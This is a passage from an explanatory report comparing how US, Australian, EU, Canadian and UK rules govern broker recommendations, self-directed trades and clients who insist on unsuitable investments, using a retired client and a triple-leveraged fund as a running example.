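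An SEC order against J.P. Morgan Securities in October 2024 came much closer to the two-fund example. The firm had recommended certain mutual funds to thousands of brokerage clients when materially cheaper exchange-traded funds with the same investment portfolios were available. It had repaid the affected clients about $15 million, and the SEC imposed no penalty in that matter, crediting the firm for reporting the problem itself. The funds may well have suited the clients who bought them, but the firm breached its duty by recommending them without properly considering the cheaper alternative. The best-interest duty therefore prohibits some recommendations that a suitability test alone would allow.

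The move from suitability to best interest would change very little about the retired client's original request. A broker who recommended the tripling fund for half her savings would probably fail the suitability test, and also having to consider cost and alternatives would only give him more ways to fail. The strongest cases for Reg BI involve more ordinary products that roughly meet the client's needs but cost her too much.

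### Retirement money and the Labor Department

American retirement savings come under another statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which the US Department of Labor administers. ERISA has its own definition of a fiduciary and strictly limits conflicts of interest. Since 1975 the department has mostly used a five-part test to decide whether someone who gives investment advice is a fiduciary. The person must advise on the value of investments or on whether to buy or sell them. The person must do so regularly, and under a mutual understanding with the client that the advice will be a primary basis for the client's decisions. The advice must also be tailored to the plan's particular needs.

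The word "regularly" matters for rollovers, in which a worker moves savings from an employer's plan to an individual retirement account. Suppose the retired client's $300,000 had been in her former employer's plan and a salesperson told her once to move all of it. That could be the most important financial advice she ever received, but he would usually not be a fiduciary under the five-part test because he advised her only once.

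The department tried to close this gap in 2016 with a rule that made much one-time retirement advice fiduciary. Firms could still take commissions under an exemption, but for many clients they first had to sign a contract promising to act in the client's best interest, which the client could enforce in court. In 2018 the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule. The court held that Congress had used "fiduciary" to describe a relationship of trust and confidence, which an ordinary sales conversation does not involve.

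A narrower rule followed in 2024 that again covered one-time advice about rollovers. It never took effect, because two federal judges in Texas suspended it nationwide. In 2025 the Justice Department under President Trump stopped defending it, as Nicholson reports in *Federal Court Vacates Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule*. The plaintiffs then asked for final judgment, which the government did not oppose. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule on 12 March 2026 in an *Order and Final Judgment* (2026). The court for the Northern District vacated it again on 17 March, along with amendments to related exemptions.

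The next day the US Department of Labor removed the 2024 rule from the federal code and restored the five-part test. 401(k) Specialist's *DOL Reverts to 5-Part Fiduciary Test* reported no immediate plans for a replacement. After two rules in ten years, the definition is again the one used in 1975. No appeals court gave a final ruling on whether the 2024 rule's narrower approach was lawful, because the government stopped defending the rule.

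The retired client would still have some protection. The InvestmentNews article *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) notes that the judgment left Reg BI and the states' best-interest standards in place. A broker who recommends a rollover into a securities account must still consider her best interest. The SEC lists factors he should weigh, including fees, the investments available, access to the money without a tax penalty, and protection from creditors. Her employer's plan might be cheaper than anything he sells. But if an insurance agent persuaded her to move the money into a fixed annuity, which is generally not a security, Reg BI would not apply and she would depend mainly on state insurance rules.

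### Australia's list of steps

Australia adopted a best-interests duty after the collapse of several financial firms, including Storm Financial and Opes Prime. *Best interests duty* (2012), from the government's Office of Impact Analysis, quotes a parliamentary committee's 2009 conclusion that advisers could comply with the existing law while giving advice that was not in their clients' best interests. American critics made a similar complaint about suitability. Australia also banned most commissions on new investment advice from 2013.

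Section 961B of the Corporations Act (available on AustLII, a free legal database) requires an adviser to act in the client's best interests in relation to the advice. The adviser can prove compliance by showing that he took seven steps, known as a safe harbour. He must identify the goals, finances and needs that the client has told him about. He must work out what advice she is seeking and which of her circumstances are relevant, and make inquiries if her information seems incomplete or wrong. If he lacks the expertise, he must decline to advise. If it would be reasonable to consider recommending a product, he must reasonably investigate products that might meet her needs. He must base his judgments on her circumstances, and take "any other step" that would reasonably be regarded as being in her best interests.

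The catch-all last step makes the list an unusual safe harbour. An adviser who has completed the first six steps can't be sure that he has finished, because the seventh depends on the general duty that the list was meant to explain. But without the catch-all, the list might encourage advisers to follow a procedure without thinking. Kenneth Hayne, who led a royal commission on the industry, observed that the section does not explicitly require the comparisons that would justify the word "best".

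The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, in *The best interests duty*, treats the general duty as primary and the steps as a defence that the adviser has to prove. It also distinguishes section 961B, which governs how the adviser arrives at the advice, from section 961G, which governs whether the resulting advice is appropriate. An adviser could follow a careful process and still give inappropriate advice, or recommend a good fund by luck without doing any research.

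The two-fund example would have much the same result as in the United States. *The car dealer's dilemma*, in the trade publication ifa, explains that an adviser may recommend a more expensive product if it has another benefit the client wants. ASIC asks whether a reasonable adviser would believe that the client was likely to be better off by following the advice. It generally expects advisers to look at competitors' products when their own firm's products don't meet the client's needs. It is not clear that this expectation applies when the firm's own fund is adequate but expensive.

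The government has changed its mind about how to reform the duty. In December 2024 the Australian Treasury (2024) planned to replace it with a duty focused on outcomes and to remove the safe-harbour steps. Then two investment schemes, Shield and First Guardian, became a national scandal. Daniel Mulino, the minister for financial services, said in his *National Press Club address and Q&A, Canberra* (2026) that almost 12,000 Australians had put more than $1 billion of retirement savings into them. He described salespeople who found clients through advertisements and unexpected calls, then passed them to advisers who "may have failed the best interest duty".

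The revised plan is much more cautious. According to the Australian Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026), the government will keep the existing duty and all the steps except the broadest, presumably the catch-all. The government regards that step as an obstacle to scaled advice, which covers a single matter instead of the client's whole finances. An adviser who has to take any other step in the client's interests may feel obliged to ask about her mortgage when she only wants to know which fund to choose. The law firm Mallesons, in *The Government's proposed superannuation consumer protection and MIS reforms*, calls the August 2026 announcement a statement of policy intention. Most of its measures still need legislation, so advisers still work under all seven steps.

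### The European test that negotiators dropped

EU law already requires investment firms to act in their clients' best interests. Its suitability rules also require a firm to assess, taking cost and complexity into account, whether an equivalent product could meet the client's profile. A European adviser choosing between the two funds would therefore have to consider the cheaper one as part of the suitability check.

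In 2023 the European Commission proposed to make this duty more exact, as part of its Retail Investment Strategy. Under its "best interest" test, an adviser would have had to assess an appropriate range of products and recommend the most cost-efficient of those that were suitable and had similar features. The adviser would also have had to offer at least one product without extra features that the client didn't need. The test would have settled the two-fund example in favour of the cheaper fund, with less room for argument than under Reg BI. But it might also have led to many disputes about whether products were similar.

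Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the test in their December 2025 agreement, as the law firm CMS explains. Advisers would still have had to recommend suitable products, but they would not have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience when the product was diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient. That exemption makes some sense for an ordinary index fund and would not have helped anyone sell a tripling fund. Member states could still have banned commissions nationally, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament EU Council agreement on retail investment package*.

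Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement in June 2026 by only 33 votes to 23. According to Arthur Cox, a week before the final vote the fund industry's European association urged members to reject it, objecting to its complexity, new value-for-money assessments and extra reporting. Many members on the left voted against it, and at least some of them wanted tougher treatment of commissions. Parliament narrowly rejected the agreement on 12 November, but its opponents would probably not agree on a replacement.

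*El Parlamento Europeo rechaza la directiva de la estrategia de inversión minorista* (El Español, 2026) considers renewed negotiation with the Council the most likely next step. This would delay publication, planned for January 2027, by at least a few months. The Commission could also withdraw the proposal, but that is less likely. New talks would presumably start from the December agreement, which no longer contains the best-interest test.

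## Orders the client decides on alone

Reg BI covers only recommendations, so a retired client can buy a triple-leveraged fund through an app without anyone checking whether it suits her, unless something the firm told or showed her counts as a recommendation. Brokers and regulators therefore often argue about whether a phone call, a list of popular shares or a notification counts as one.

### What counts as a recommendation

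Regulators apply the call-to-action test in any setting. The test also weighs how closely a firm tailored its message to the client or to a small group. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), which are staff views without legal force, apply it to ordinary remarks. A broker at a dinner party can tell another guest that he has helped a mutual friend invest for years, hand over his card and suggest a call on Monday, because this does not by itself urge anyone to open an account or buy anything. A broker who is changing firms can tell his clients where he is going, but if he tries to persuade them to move their accounts with him, there is a significant possibility that he is making a recommendation.

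Telling a client how much the tax rules let her pay into a retirement account is education. So is telling her that she must withdraw a minimum amount this year, unless the broker also tells her which fund to sell to raise the money.

*Economic Suicide* (Black and Gross, 2003), a law-review article about clients who ruin themselves with their own trades, gives two online examples from guidance the NASD issued in 2001. A firm is not recommending shares when its website lets clients look up data on a broad range of them, but it is making recommendations when it uses data-mining software to analyse a client's finances or online activity and then sends her specific suggestions.

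An article explaining how leveraged funds work would not count as a recommendation under this test, because it is the same for every reader and doesn't encourage anyone to trade. A message telling all clients that the index rose 3 percent yesterday is closer to news than to advice. But suppose the app notifies the retired client that she has $150,000 in idle cash, that the tripling fund gained 9 percent yesterday, and that she can buy it with one tap. The firm would struggle to deny that this is a recommendation, because the notification names a product, uses her account data and invites her to trade. Many real messages are harder to classify, such as a price alert for a share the client chose to follow.

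The test for a recommendation could have been much broader or narrower. In 1996 the NASD said that a recommendation included any time a broker brought a specific security to a customer's attention, by any means, which would cover almost any list of named shares. Committees of the securities industry's trade association preferred to limit the term to a specific communication from a broker to a customer at a specific time, which would probably exclude all such lists.

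Reg BI also applies when a broker recommends that a client open a self-directed account, even if the broker will never recommend a trade in it. The SEC's staff interpret account recommendations broadly and mention accounts with margin (borrowing from the broker to invest) or access to options. A broker could therefore breach the rule by recommending an options account to the retired client, even though it would owe her no best-interest duty over the options she later chose herself.

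### Lists, prompts and the Robinhood case

Massachusetts tested how far these ideas extend to a trading app. In March 2020 its securities regulator, the Secretary of the Commonwealth, adopted a fiduciary rule for brokers because he considered Reg BI too weak. The rule requires brokers to give investment advice and make recommendations without regard to anyone's interests except the customer's. Ropes & Gray's *Massachusetts Court Validates Broker-Dealer Fiduciary Duty Rule* (2023) notes that it also binds out-of-state brokers who advise retail customers in Massachusetts.

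The Secretary then brought an administrative case against Robinhood, whose customers trade through an app and a website. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (2023), he accused the firm of encouraging inexperienced people to trade often and take unsuitable risks. He argued that Robinhood made recommendations through lists with titles such as "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers", and through features that encouraged customers to keep using the app. He also alleged that Robinhood had targeted young people with little or no experience, suffered repeated outages, and ignored its own procedures when approving customers for options trading. Robinhood denied the allegations and said that, as a self-directed broker, it makes no recommendations.

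Robinhood also sued to strike down the rule. It won in a lower court in March 2022, according to the retirement-plan advisers' association NAPA, but the state's highest court reversed that ruling on 25 August 2023. Robinhood had argued that the regulator's power to punish "unethical or dishonest" conduct was limited to existing industry norms, which had always held brokers to a lower standard than advisers. The court replied that brokers had themselves abandoned the old norms by giving more advice, using titles such as "financial adviser", and finding new ways to earn money. It also held that Reg BI did not prevent a state from setting a stricter standard.

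The court did not decide whether Robinhood had recommended anything. It treated this as a factual dispute that did not affect the rule's validity, and sent the case back for further proceedings. The whole accusation of a fiduciary breach depends on this dispute, because the Massachusetts rule, like Reg BI, applies only to advice and recommendations. If a list of popular shares is neither, Robinhood owes no duty under either rule to a customer who picks a share from it.

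Robinhood can reasonably argue that the lists are not recommendations, because they are the same for everyone and newspapers have long printed lists of the most active shares. The Secretary could answer that a newspaper doesn't place the list one tap away from an order form, or earn money when a reader buys. The order form does make a list look more like a call to action. The earnings show that the firm has a motive, but motive is not part of the test.

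In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have avoided the problem of classification. It covered predictive data analytics, broadly meaning technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Brokers and advisers would have had to look for conflicts of interest in how they used such technology with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put the firm's interest first, whether or not the firm had recommended a trade. A firm could have broken the rule without recommending any shares if its app learned which prompts made a client trade more and sent her those prompts because each trade earned the firm money. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

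### Why a broker might mark an order "unsolicited"

Brokers' order records commonly show whether the broker solicited the order. If a salesman telephones the retired client, persuades her to buy the tripling fund and marks the order "unsolicited", the record will falsely show that she asked for the fund on her own. His supervisor then has less reason to ask why he thought it suited her or what alternatives he considered. Some other protections also don't apply to unsolicited orders. For example, the federal rules on penny stocks (very cheap shares in small companies) exempt transactions that the broker did not recommend. If the client later complains, the salesman can use the record to support his best defence, which is that he never recommended the fund.

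Marking an order "unsolicited" doesn't change the broker's duty to the client, which depends on what the broker told the client. SEC staff say that a client can't waive Reg BI's protections, so the client's signature under the word "unsolicited" wouldn't release the broker. FINRA can also discipline a broker for a false "unsolicited" mark as an inaccurate record, without proving that the trade was unsuitable.

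A single order falsely marked as unsolicited is hard to detect, but a pattern is easier to spot. Suppose a broker has 200 clients, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of independently deciding to buy a certain obscure share in a given week. The chance that five or more do so is about one in 460,000. If the broker recorded five unsolicited orders for that share in one week, a supervisor should probably listen to the phone calls. The calculation would not hold if the share had just been in the news, because the clients' decisions would no longer be independent.

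Some orders can be hard even for an honest broker to mark as solicited or unsolicited. In *Beckstrom v. Parnell*, a 1998 Louisiana case, a client proposed switching his mutual funds, and the broker sent him information about funds that met his criteria. The client did his own research, discussed it with the broker and then gave the orders. The client had the idea and made the final decision, but the broker helped choose which funds he considered.

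### Advice at one firm, a trade at another

Reg BI does not require a broker to refuse an order that contradicts the broker's own advice. Whether the broker may refuse, and what warnings the broker should give, are separate questions.

The SEC's staff consider a client who receives a recommendation from Firm A, where she already has an account, but makes the trade at Firm B. Firm A's recommendation must comply with Reg BI when it is made, even though Firm A may earn nothing from the trade. Reg BI does not apply to Firm B if it has recommended nothing and the client places the order in a self-directed account there. If she discusses the trade with someone at Firm B first, Reg BI might apply to Firm B, depending on what that person tells her.

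So Firm B, which profits from the trade, may owe no best-interest duty, while Firm A, which earned nothing, does. This is reasonable for a rule about the quality of advice, because otherwise Firm A could avoid responsibility by giving bad advice and telling clients to act on it elsewhere. But it also lets Firm B carry out a terrible trade without ever learning why the client wanted it.

### Leib, de Kwiatkowski and the broker's limited duty

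Clients who sue over losses on their own orders have usually done so under state law, for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty. The cases mostly concern nondiscretionary accounts, in which the broker needs the client's authorisation for each trade.

Courts often cite *Leib v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith* (1978), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sheldon Leib, an accountant and tax consultant, controlled his own margin account. His broker suggested securities and discussed them with him, according to Feldman's summary of the case for law students. Leib traded actively and later accused the broker of churning. Black and Gross explain that the court held the broker had no duty to warn Leib that such heavy trading was unlikely to be profitable, because Leib controlled the account.

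Under *Leib*, the broker still had to tell the client about the risks of buying or selling a particular security, in as much detail as the client's intelligence and experience required. But this duty ended when the trade was complete, so it didn't extend to the dangers of an overall strategy. So a broker might have to explain the risk of one option but could then say nothing as the client bought 200 of them.

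Courts look beyond the form the client signed to decide who controls the account. They consider her age, education and investing experience, and whether a personal relationship with the broker makes her likely to follow his advice every time. Frequent trades without her prior approval suggest that the broker is in control, while frequent conversations about decisions suggest that she is. A broker who has in effect taken over an account owes the broader duties that come with a discretionary account.

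The best-known test of the limited duty involved far more money. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, who founded an aircraft leasing and sales company, made $219 million in about four months of 1992 and 1993 by betting on the US dollar through Bear Stearns. In October 1994, by his account, his broker told him it was time to buy the dollar again. Within a month, de Kwiatkowski had bet against four other currencies with futures contracts worth $6.5 billion.

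Bear Stearns required $300 million in collateral, about 4.6 percent of the position. If the four currencies had risen by that much against the dollar, his losses would have equalled the collateral. By 21 December he was $228 million ahead. A week later he lost $112 million in one day, about 1.7 percent of the full position. When he closed the last of his contracts in March 1995, his net loss since October was $215 million. Even so, his two rounds of betting on the dollar at Bear Stearns had left him about $4 million ahead.

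He sued, claiming that the firm should have warned him about the risks and passed on gloomier forecasts. In May 2000 a jury found Bear Stearns negligent and awarded him $111.5 million, and the judge added $53 million in interest. The Second Circuit reversed the judgment in *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co., Inc.* (2002), so he received nothing.

De Kwiatkowski argued that Bear Stearns had voluntarily done much more than take orders, not that every broker must supervise its clients' trades. The firm had advertised a premium service, his broker often telephoned him several times a day, and two of its chief economists told him that the dollar was undervalued. He testified that he never received a February 1995 report in which two salesmen in the firm's futures department turned pessimistic about the dollar. The trial judge agreed that a firm that takes on such a role must perform it with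 reasonable care.

The appeals court held that a broker who gives advice occasionally does not have to keep giving it between trades. Otherwise, a client who lost money could search the broker's files for something the broker had not sent him, then testify that it would have changed his mind. De Kwiatkowski had also signed agreements making him solely responsible for his investments. The court recognised that special circumstances can increase a broker's duties, but only when they make the client dependent on the broker, such as when the client has impaired faculties, has an unusually close relationship with the broker, or is so unsophisticated that the broker effectively controls the account. De Kwiatkowski's wealth, experience and "gluttonous appetite for risk" counted against him.

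Bear Stearns could still have been liable for unauthorised trades, for withholding facts material to a particular trade, or for advice that was unsound when it gave it. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which had represented the securities industry's trade association in the appeal, welcomed the ruling at a time when investors' lawyers were trying to expand firms' duties to retail customers. But de Kwiatkowski, a currency speculator who had already lost nearly $70 million elsewhere in 1990, is an odd model for an ordinary retail customer. The retired client knows far less than he did, but to benefit from the exception she would have to show that she depended on her broker, which would be hard if she had only ever used an app.

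### "Economic suicide" claims

Some clients have argued that a broker must protect them from "economic suicide", meaning ruin through trades they chose themselves. Black and Gross, who ran a securities arbitration clinic at Pace Law School, found no court decision that required a broker to refuse an unsuitable order from a client who controlled the account. A broker had no duty to intervene even if he knew the client was taking unsuitable risks and did not understand them.

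The clients came closest to winning when they claimed only that they were owed a warning. The client in *Beckstrom* was an elderly, once knowledgeable investor who had recently had a stroke and told his broker that he was looking to him for guidance. The Louisiana court held that the broker, who knew about this decline, should have given him an explicit written warning of the high costs of switching funds.

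In *Gochnauer v. A.G. Edwards* (1987), a broker recommended an outside options trader to a couple with conservative goals. The couple hired the trader after he guaranteed them a 15 percent return. The Eleventh Circuit held that the broker should have warned them of the risks. In both cases the broker knew the clients well and had given some advice, so neither case helps much with a client whom the firm knows only by an account number.

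Lawyers have compared the broker to a bartender who keeps serving a drunk customer. Black and Gross, although sympathetic to investors, don't find this persuasive, because the harm from reckless trading is less obvious in advance than the harm from drink, and in many states a bartender is liable only to the drunk's victims. They also don't think a duty to rescue would help, because the law rarely recognises one, and the exceptions involve emergencies and serious physical danger.

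Most disputes between brokers and clients go to arbitration instead of court, and newspapers had reported that arbitrators were making brokers pay for failing to stop reckless clients. Black and Gross examined more than 100 awards that involved such a claim. Most clients who relied on this claim alone received nothing. One man argued that the firm should have noticed from his trading that he was a compulsive gambler. The arbitrator called the claim "outrageous" and held that the firm did not have to save him from himself. Another client, who placed her orders through Fidelity's automated telephone system, claimed that Fidelity should have stopped her risky trading after she fell ill. She lost and had to pay hearing fees.

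When clients won, there was usually another explanation, such as a recommendation or a breach of the special rules on options. Joel Peterzell, an active options trader, lost heavily in the crash of October 1987. Arbitrators awarded him almost $150,000 against Dean Witter, finding that the firm's own compliance manual created a duty to act once he was clearly heading for ruin, even though he controlled the account. His broker had talked to him very often, known his net worth and supplied research to encourage more trades, and the compliance department had asked about the account several times. Peterzell also won $39,500 against Charles Schwab, although the panel found that he had given the firm false information.

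The Dean Witter award relied on the firm's manual. If a firm becomes liable for breaking its own strict rules, its lawyers may advise it to write looser ones. Several courts have refused to let clients sue over internal rules for this reason. Arbitration awards are also weak evidence about the law, because arbitrators usually give no reasons and their awards do not bind later panels. Some awards are never published.

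Online trading makes such claims harder to win. The law firm Simpson Thacher described an early one by Lael Desmond, a 27-year-old graduate student who traded on margin through Ameritrade. His claim raised the question of what duty, if any, an online broker has to stop a customer from ruining himself by trading. The facts that helped Peterzell, especially that his broker talked to him constantly and knew his finances, are mostly missing when a client only uses a website. The website's operator may have more data about the client than Peterzell's broker had, but no court or panel in Black and Gross's survey treated data as equivalent to a personal relationship.

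### What an order-taking broker still owes

A broker that gives no advice must still carry out the client's orders accurately and promptly, and must not trade without her authorisation. *Common Fact Patterns of Stockbroker Fraud and Misconduct* reproduces the Eleventh Circuit's list of brokers' duties, which includes performing orders in the manner best suited to the customer's interests. Brokers must also seek the most favourable terms reasonably available, a duty known as best execution.

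This duty matters more on platforms that charge no commission. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted that payment for order flow arguably tempts a broker to send orders to the trading firm that pays it most rather than the one that offers clients the best price. If the tripling fund costs $50 a share, the retired client's $150,000 buys 3,000 shares. Paying one cent more per share would cost her $30, which would not appear on her statement as a fee.

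Brokers must also not mislead a client about material facts. If she asks about a product's risks, a broker who explains only some of them may be liable, even if buying the product was her idea.

Options are the main exception to the principle that a firm need not judge a trade it did not recommend. Before letting a client trade options, a firm must give her a document describing the risks and decide whether options trading is suitable for her. Black and Gross describe this requirement under the NASD's rules, and FINRA's rules still require firms to approve accounts for options. Further procedures apply to clients who want to sell options without owning the shares to back them.

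The extra caution is easy to justify. Suppose a client receives $200 for an option that lets someone else buy 100 shares from her at $50 each. If the share price rises to *S* dollars, above $50, and she doesn't own the shares, she loses

100 × (*S* − 50) − 200

dollars. At $90 a share the loss is $3,800, and there is no limit to how large it can get.

A client whose economic suicide claim fails can still recover some losses because of a procedural breach. One 19-year-old student, who earned $5.50 an hour in a part-time job, complained that his brokerage firm should never have let him place unsuitable options trades. The arbitrator rejected that claim but awarded him $6,400 for options losses from before the firm had a signed options agreement, because trading without one broke the firm's own policy.

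Margin rules are less useful to clients. They limit how much a client can borrow against her investments, and firms must disclose the risks of borrowing. But courts have consistently held that the collateral requirements primarily protect the lending firm, so a client generally can't sue because the firm let her borrow too much. She may have a claim if the firm changes its margin requirement without telling her and then sells her holdings without her authorisation, as happened in one case that the Second Circuit cites.

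The retired client could buy the triple-leveraged fund without going through the checks for options trading or for borrowing from the broker. The leverage is inside the fund, so she wouldn't be trading options, and she wouldn't be borrowing if she paid cash. Checks that apply to a type of account can miss a similar risk when it is sold as an ordinary share.

### Free choice on a designed platform

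The usual argument for leaving clients alone is that their money belongs to them. Courts have added that freedom carries responsibility, and that letting clients recover losses on their own bets would give them free insurance. Suppose a client places an even-odds bet of *B* dollars and has a probability *q* of making her broker repay any loss. Her expected gain is

½*B* − ½(1 − *q*)*B* = *qB*/2

If the client has no chance of repayment, the bet is worth nothing to her on average. With a 30 percent chance, a $10,000 bet is worth $1,500 to her and a $100,000 bet is worth $15,000, at the broker's expense. She would have a reason to bet more, and the broker would presumably recover the cost from its other clients.

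This is a good argument against making brokers repay losses, but a much weaker one against checks before a trade, because a firm that asks a few questions before approving an options account isn't insuring the client against losses. The objection to such checks is that they are intrusive and slow, and will sometimes stop a competent adult from making a trade she understands.

The argument from autonomy also assumes that the choice was really the client's. A self-directed client trades through screens designed by the platform, and a platform that earns money from order flow has a reason to design them to encourage more trading. Black and Gross complained in 2003 that discount brokers' "get rich quick" advertising had lured inexperienced people into the market. An app is more powerful than an advertisement because the platform can use it to learn what makes each client respond.

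Defenders of the platforms can reply that every list needs some order, and even alphabetical order favours some shares. Robinhood also credits its business model with opening the market to more people and pushing other brokers to drop their commissions, which benefits anyone who trades sensibly.

If a platform shows a list of popular shares to a million clients and one in 500 buys something because of it, the list causes 2,000 purchases. A telephone salesman who persuades half of his 100 clients causes 50. The recommendation test easily covers the salesman but may not cover the list, because it depends on how closely a message is addressed to one person, not on how many people act on it. The salesman does have much more influence on any single client, so the law has good reason to treat him as that client's adviser.

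A conflict-of-interest rule like the one the SEC withdrew seems to suit the list better than pretending the list is personal advice. Such a rule could stop a firm from designing its screens to increase trading at clients' expense, while leaving clients free to trade. But it would not protect the retired client if she had read about the tripling fund in a newspaper and searched for it by name.

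## Clients who insist, and trades allowed after a warning

A firm that receives an order for an unsuitable trade can carry it out after explaining the problem, offering a better alternative and recording the client's decision. US rules mostly let a broker skip these steps when the order is unsolicited. Canada requires many firms to take them, and the UK expects something similar from firms that have given advice. EU law requires a narrower warning from firms that haven't given advice.

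### Canada's three steps

Section 13.3 of National Instrument 31-103, whose Quebec version is the Autorité des marchés financiers' *Regulation 31-103* (2026), requires a firm to check suitability before it buys or sells anything for a client, whoever proposed the trade. The firm must consider the client's profile, the product, its costs, the trade's effect on the concentration and liquidity of her account, and a reasonable range of alternatives that the firm offers. It must also put her interest first when making the trade.

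If her order fails this check, the firm may still carry it out, but only after it tells her the basis for its conclusion, recommends an alternative that would pass, and receives "recorded confirmation" that she wants to go ahead anyway.

Suppose the retired client calls a Canadian broker and asks for $150,000 of the tripling fund. The broker starts with her risk profile. Under the policy that explains the rule, published by New Brunswick's regulator (FCNB, 2026), the profile should reflect the lower of her willingness to take risk and her ability to bear losses. This fixes the problem with questionnaires that average the two, so her boldness can't make up for her thin savings. The broker then has to tell her why the order is unsuitable. A good explanation would be that she lives off the money, that half of it would be in one product, and that the daily reset can lose her money even if the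 index ends the year where it started. Telling her only that the fund is high risk would not be enough.

Next the broker has to recommend something suitable, perhaps the mixed fund costing 0.2 percent a year from the earlier example. Leaving the money in cash could presumably count too, since the policy treats how much cash to hold as part of suitability. If the client still wants the tripling fund, the broker records her confirmation, which need not be on paper. The trade newspaper Investment Executive tells advisers that a recording of the call is enough if the firm keeps it.

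An older version of the rule, quoted by the investor-advocacy group FAIR Canada, required a firm only to tell the client that it thought the trade unsuitable and wait for her to repeat the instruction. In practice, according to Mondaq's *Don't go down with your client's ship*, advisers marked the trade "unsolicited", and that was normally enough unless the client denied that the trade was her idea. FCNB now considers the mark insufficient and expects the firm to advise the client against proceeding. It adds that a firm has no obligation to accept the order, so a firm that completes the three steps may still refuse to trade.

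If a client keeps an unsuitable investment after buying it, the policy suggests that the firm might also recommend changes to her other holdings to keep the whole account suitable. Suppose the tripling fund fell 53 percent, as the fund in the SEC's example did. The retired client would lose $79,500 if her other $150,000 were in deposits, but $109,500 if it were in shares that fell 20 percent over the same period.

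### Canadian firms that can skip the steps

Section 13.3 doesn't apply when the client is a registered firm, a Canadian financial institution or a Schedule III bank (a foreign bank authorised to operate a branch in Canada). It also doesn't apply to a dealer that trades only on the instructions of a registered adviser acting for the client, or to an investment fund manager acting in that role.

"Permitted clients" can waive the suitability check in writing. They include large institutions and individuals with more than C$5 million in financial assets, although an individual can't waive it for an account the firm manages. The retired client has far too little money to qualify.

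The exemption most likely to affect the retired client is for order-execution-only dealers, the Canadian name for self-directed platforms. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which supervises them, explains in its *Guidance on order execution only account services and activities* that they may not recommend anything and don't have to judge whether a trade is suitable. They must still decide whether a do-it-yourself account is appropriate for the client, both when she opens it and afterwards. Warning signs include trouble completing the online application, a request for a margin account without the experience or assets for one, and attempts to get personal recommendations. If the client fills in the form easily and asks for nothing unusual, she can probably open an account and buy the fund without hearing any of what the full-service broker had to tell her.

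Guidance that CIRO (2026) announced on 12 March allows platforms to show factual alerts when a client places an order, including alerts about highly leveraged products. Platforms can also use a client's own data to warn her that she is trading too much. But these alerts are optional, and a platform that earns money from trading has little reason to show them.

CIRO is stricter than US regulators about messages that encourage clients to trade. In Canada, telling every client that now is a good time to buy a certain share can count as a recommendation, even if the message isn't tailored to anyone. In its guidance, CIRO also treats features designed to increase trading without a clear benefit to clients as a possible conflict of interest, which platforms should generally avoid. This is fairly close to the rule on predictive technology that the SEC proposed in 2023 and withdrew in 2025.

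### The UK's insistent clients

The UK's procedure starts later than Canada's, because it applies only after a firm has given advice. The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) defines an insistent client as someone who has received a personal recommendation, decides on a different transaction, and wants the firm to arrange it. A client who orders the tripling fund without first receiving a recommendation doesn't meet this definition, even if she insists on the trade.

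If the firm goes ahead, it should tell the client that it has not recommended the transaction and that the transaction goes against its advice. It should explain why, what the risks are, and why it recommended something else. The firm should then get her acknowledgement that the transaction goes against its recommendation and that the firm is carrying it out at her request. The acknowledgement should be in her own words "where possible". The firm should keep it, along with a record of the advice and its communications with her.

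This is all guidance on complying with broader rules, such as the duty to act in the client's best interests, so it uses "should" where the Canadian rule sets conditions. Reichman reported in *FCA unveils three step process to deal with insistent clients* that an earlier factsheet had confirmed that no rule stopped advisers from doing business against their own advice. Unlike in Canada, the firm doesn't have to find the client an alternative at this point, because its original recommendation already was one.

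A client's own words are better evidence of understanding than a ticked box. Reichman's *Ask insistent clients to put it in writing, advisers urged* quotes Richard Nuttall, a compliance officer at the support firm SimplyBiz, who wanted handwritten notes because a signature under a typed statement may not prove that the client understands what she is doing. If the retired client writes that she could lose $80,000 and would then have to sell her flat, she has probably understood. But the file would look the same if she had copied out a sentence the adviser dictated.

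In the factsheet, the FCA also wanted firms to tailor their questions to the client and follow up inconsistent answers before the client insists, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA outlines poor practice when advising insistent clients*. In one example of poor practice, the firm gave a client no information about debt counselling or restructuring her loans. A person who insists on cashing in a pension to clear her debts may have a good goal but not know another way to reach it.

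### How pension transfers strained the procedure

Insistent clients became a serious problem in the UK because of defined benefit pensions, which pay a guaranteed income for life. Many members can exchange that income for a lump sum in another pension. Since 2015, members with benefits worth more than £30,000 have had to take regulated advice before transferring, but they do not have to follow it. So people who had already decided to transfer went to advisers because the law required it. Investment Week's *FCA outlines five steps for handling insistent clients* reports that the problem grew worse as such transfers boomed.

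Advisers had a financial reason to go along with clients who insisted on a transfer. Many charged only if the transfer went ahead, until the regulator banned most such charges in October 2020. An adviser charging 2 percent on a £250,000 transfer would earn £5,000 if the client transferred and nothing if she kept her pension.

Panacea Adviser (2016) describes an abuse in which a firm advised a client not to transfer, labelled her insistent, and then recommended where to put the transferred money, all in one process and often in a single document. The file contained the right advice, but the client might never have had a real chance to consider it. Neither the regulator nor the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints, found such files convincing. Under the guidance, firms should now make clear that any further recommendation is separate from the original advice and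 doesn't change its conclusions. This is sensible, but a client who reads advice not to transfer on one page and an investment plan on the next can easily conclude that the adviser doesn't object much to the transfer.

WealthBriefing's *When customers refuse to follow compliant personal recommendations* notes that some honest firms wouldn't deal with insistent clients, and that many pension providers wouldn't accept a transfer without a positive recommendation. So a client could have the legal right to ignore her adviser and still find nobody willing to move her money. These refusals may have been better protection than any paperwork for the many people who would be worse off after transferring.

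### The Consumer Duty and targeted support

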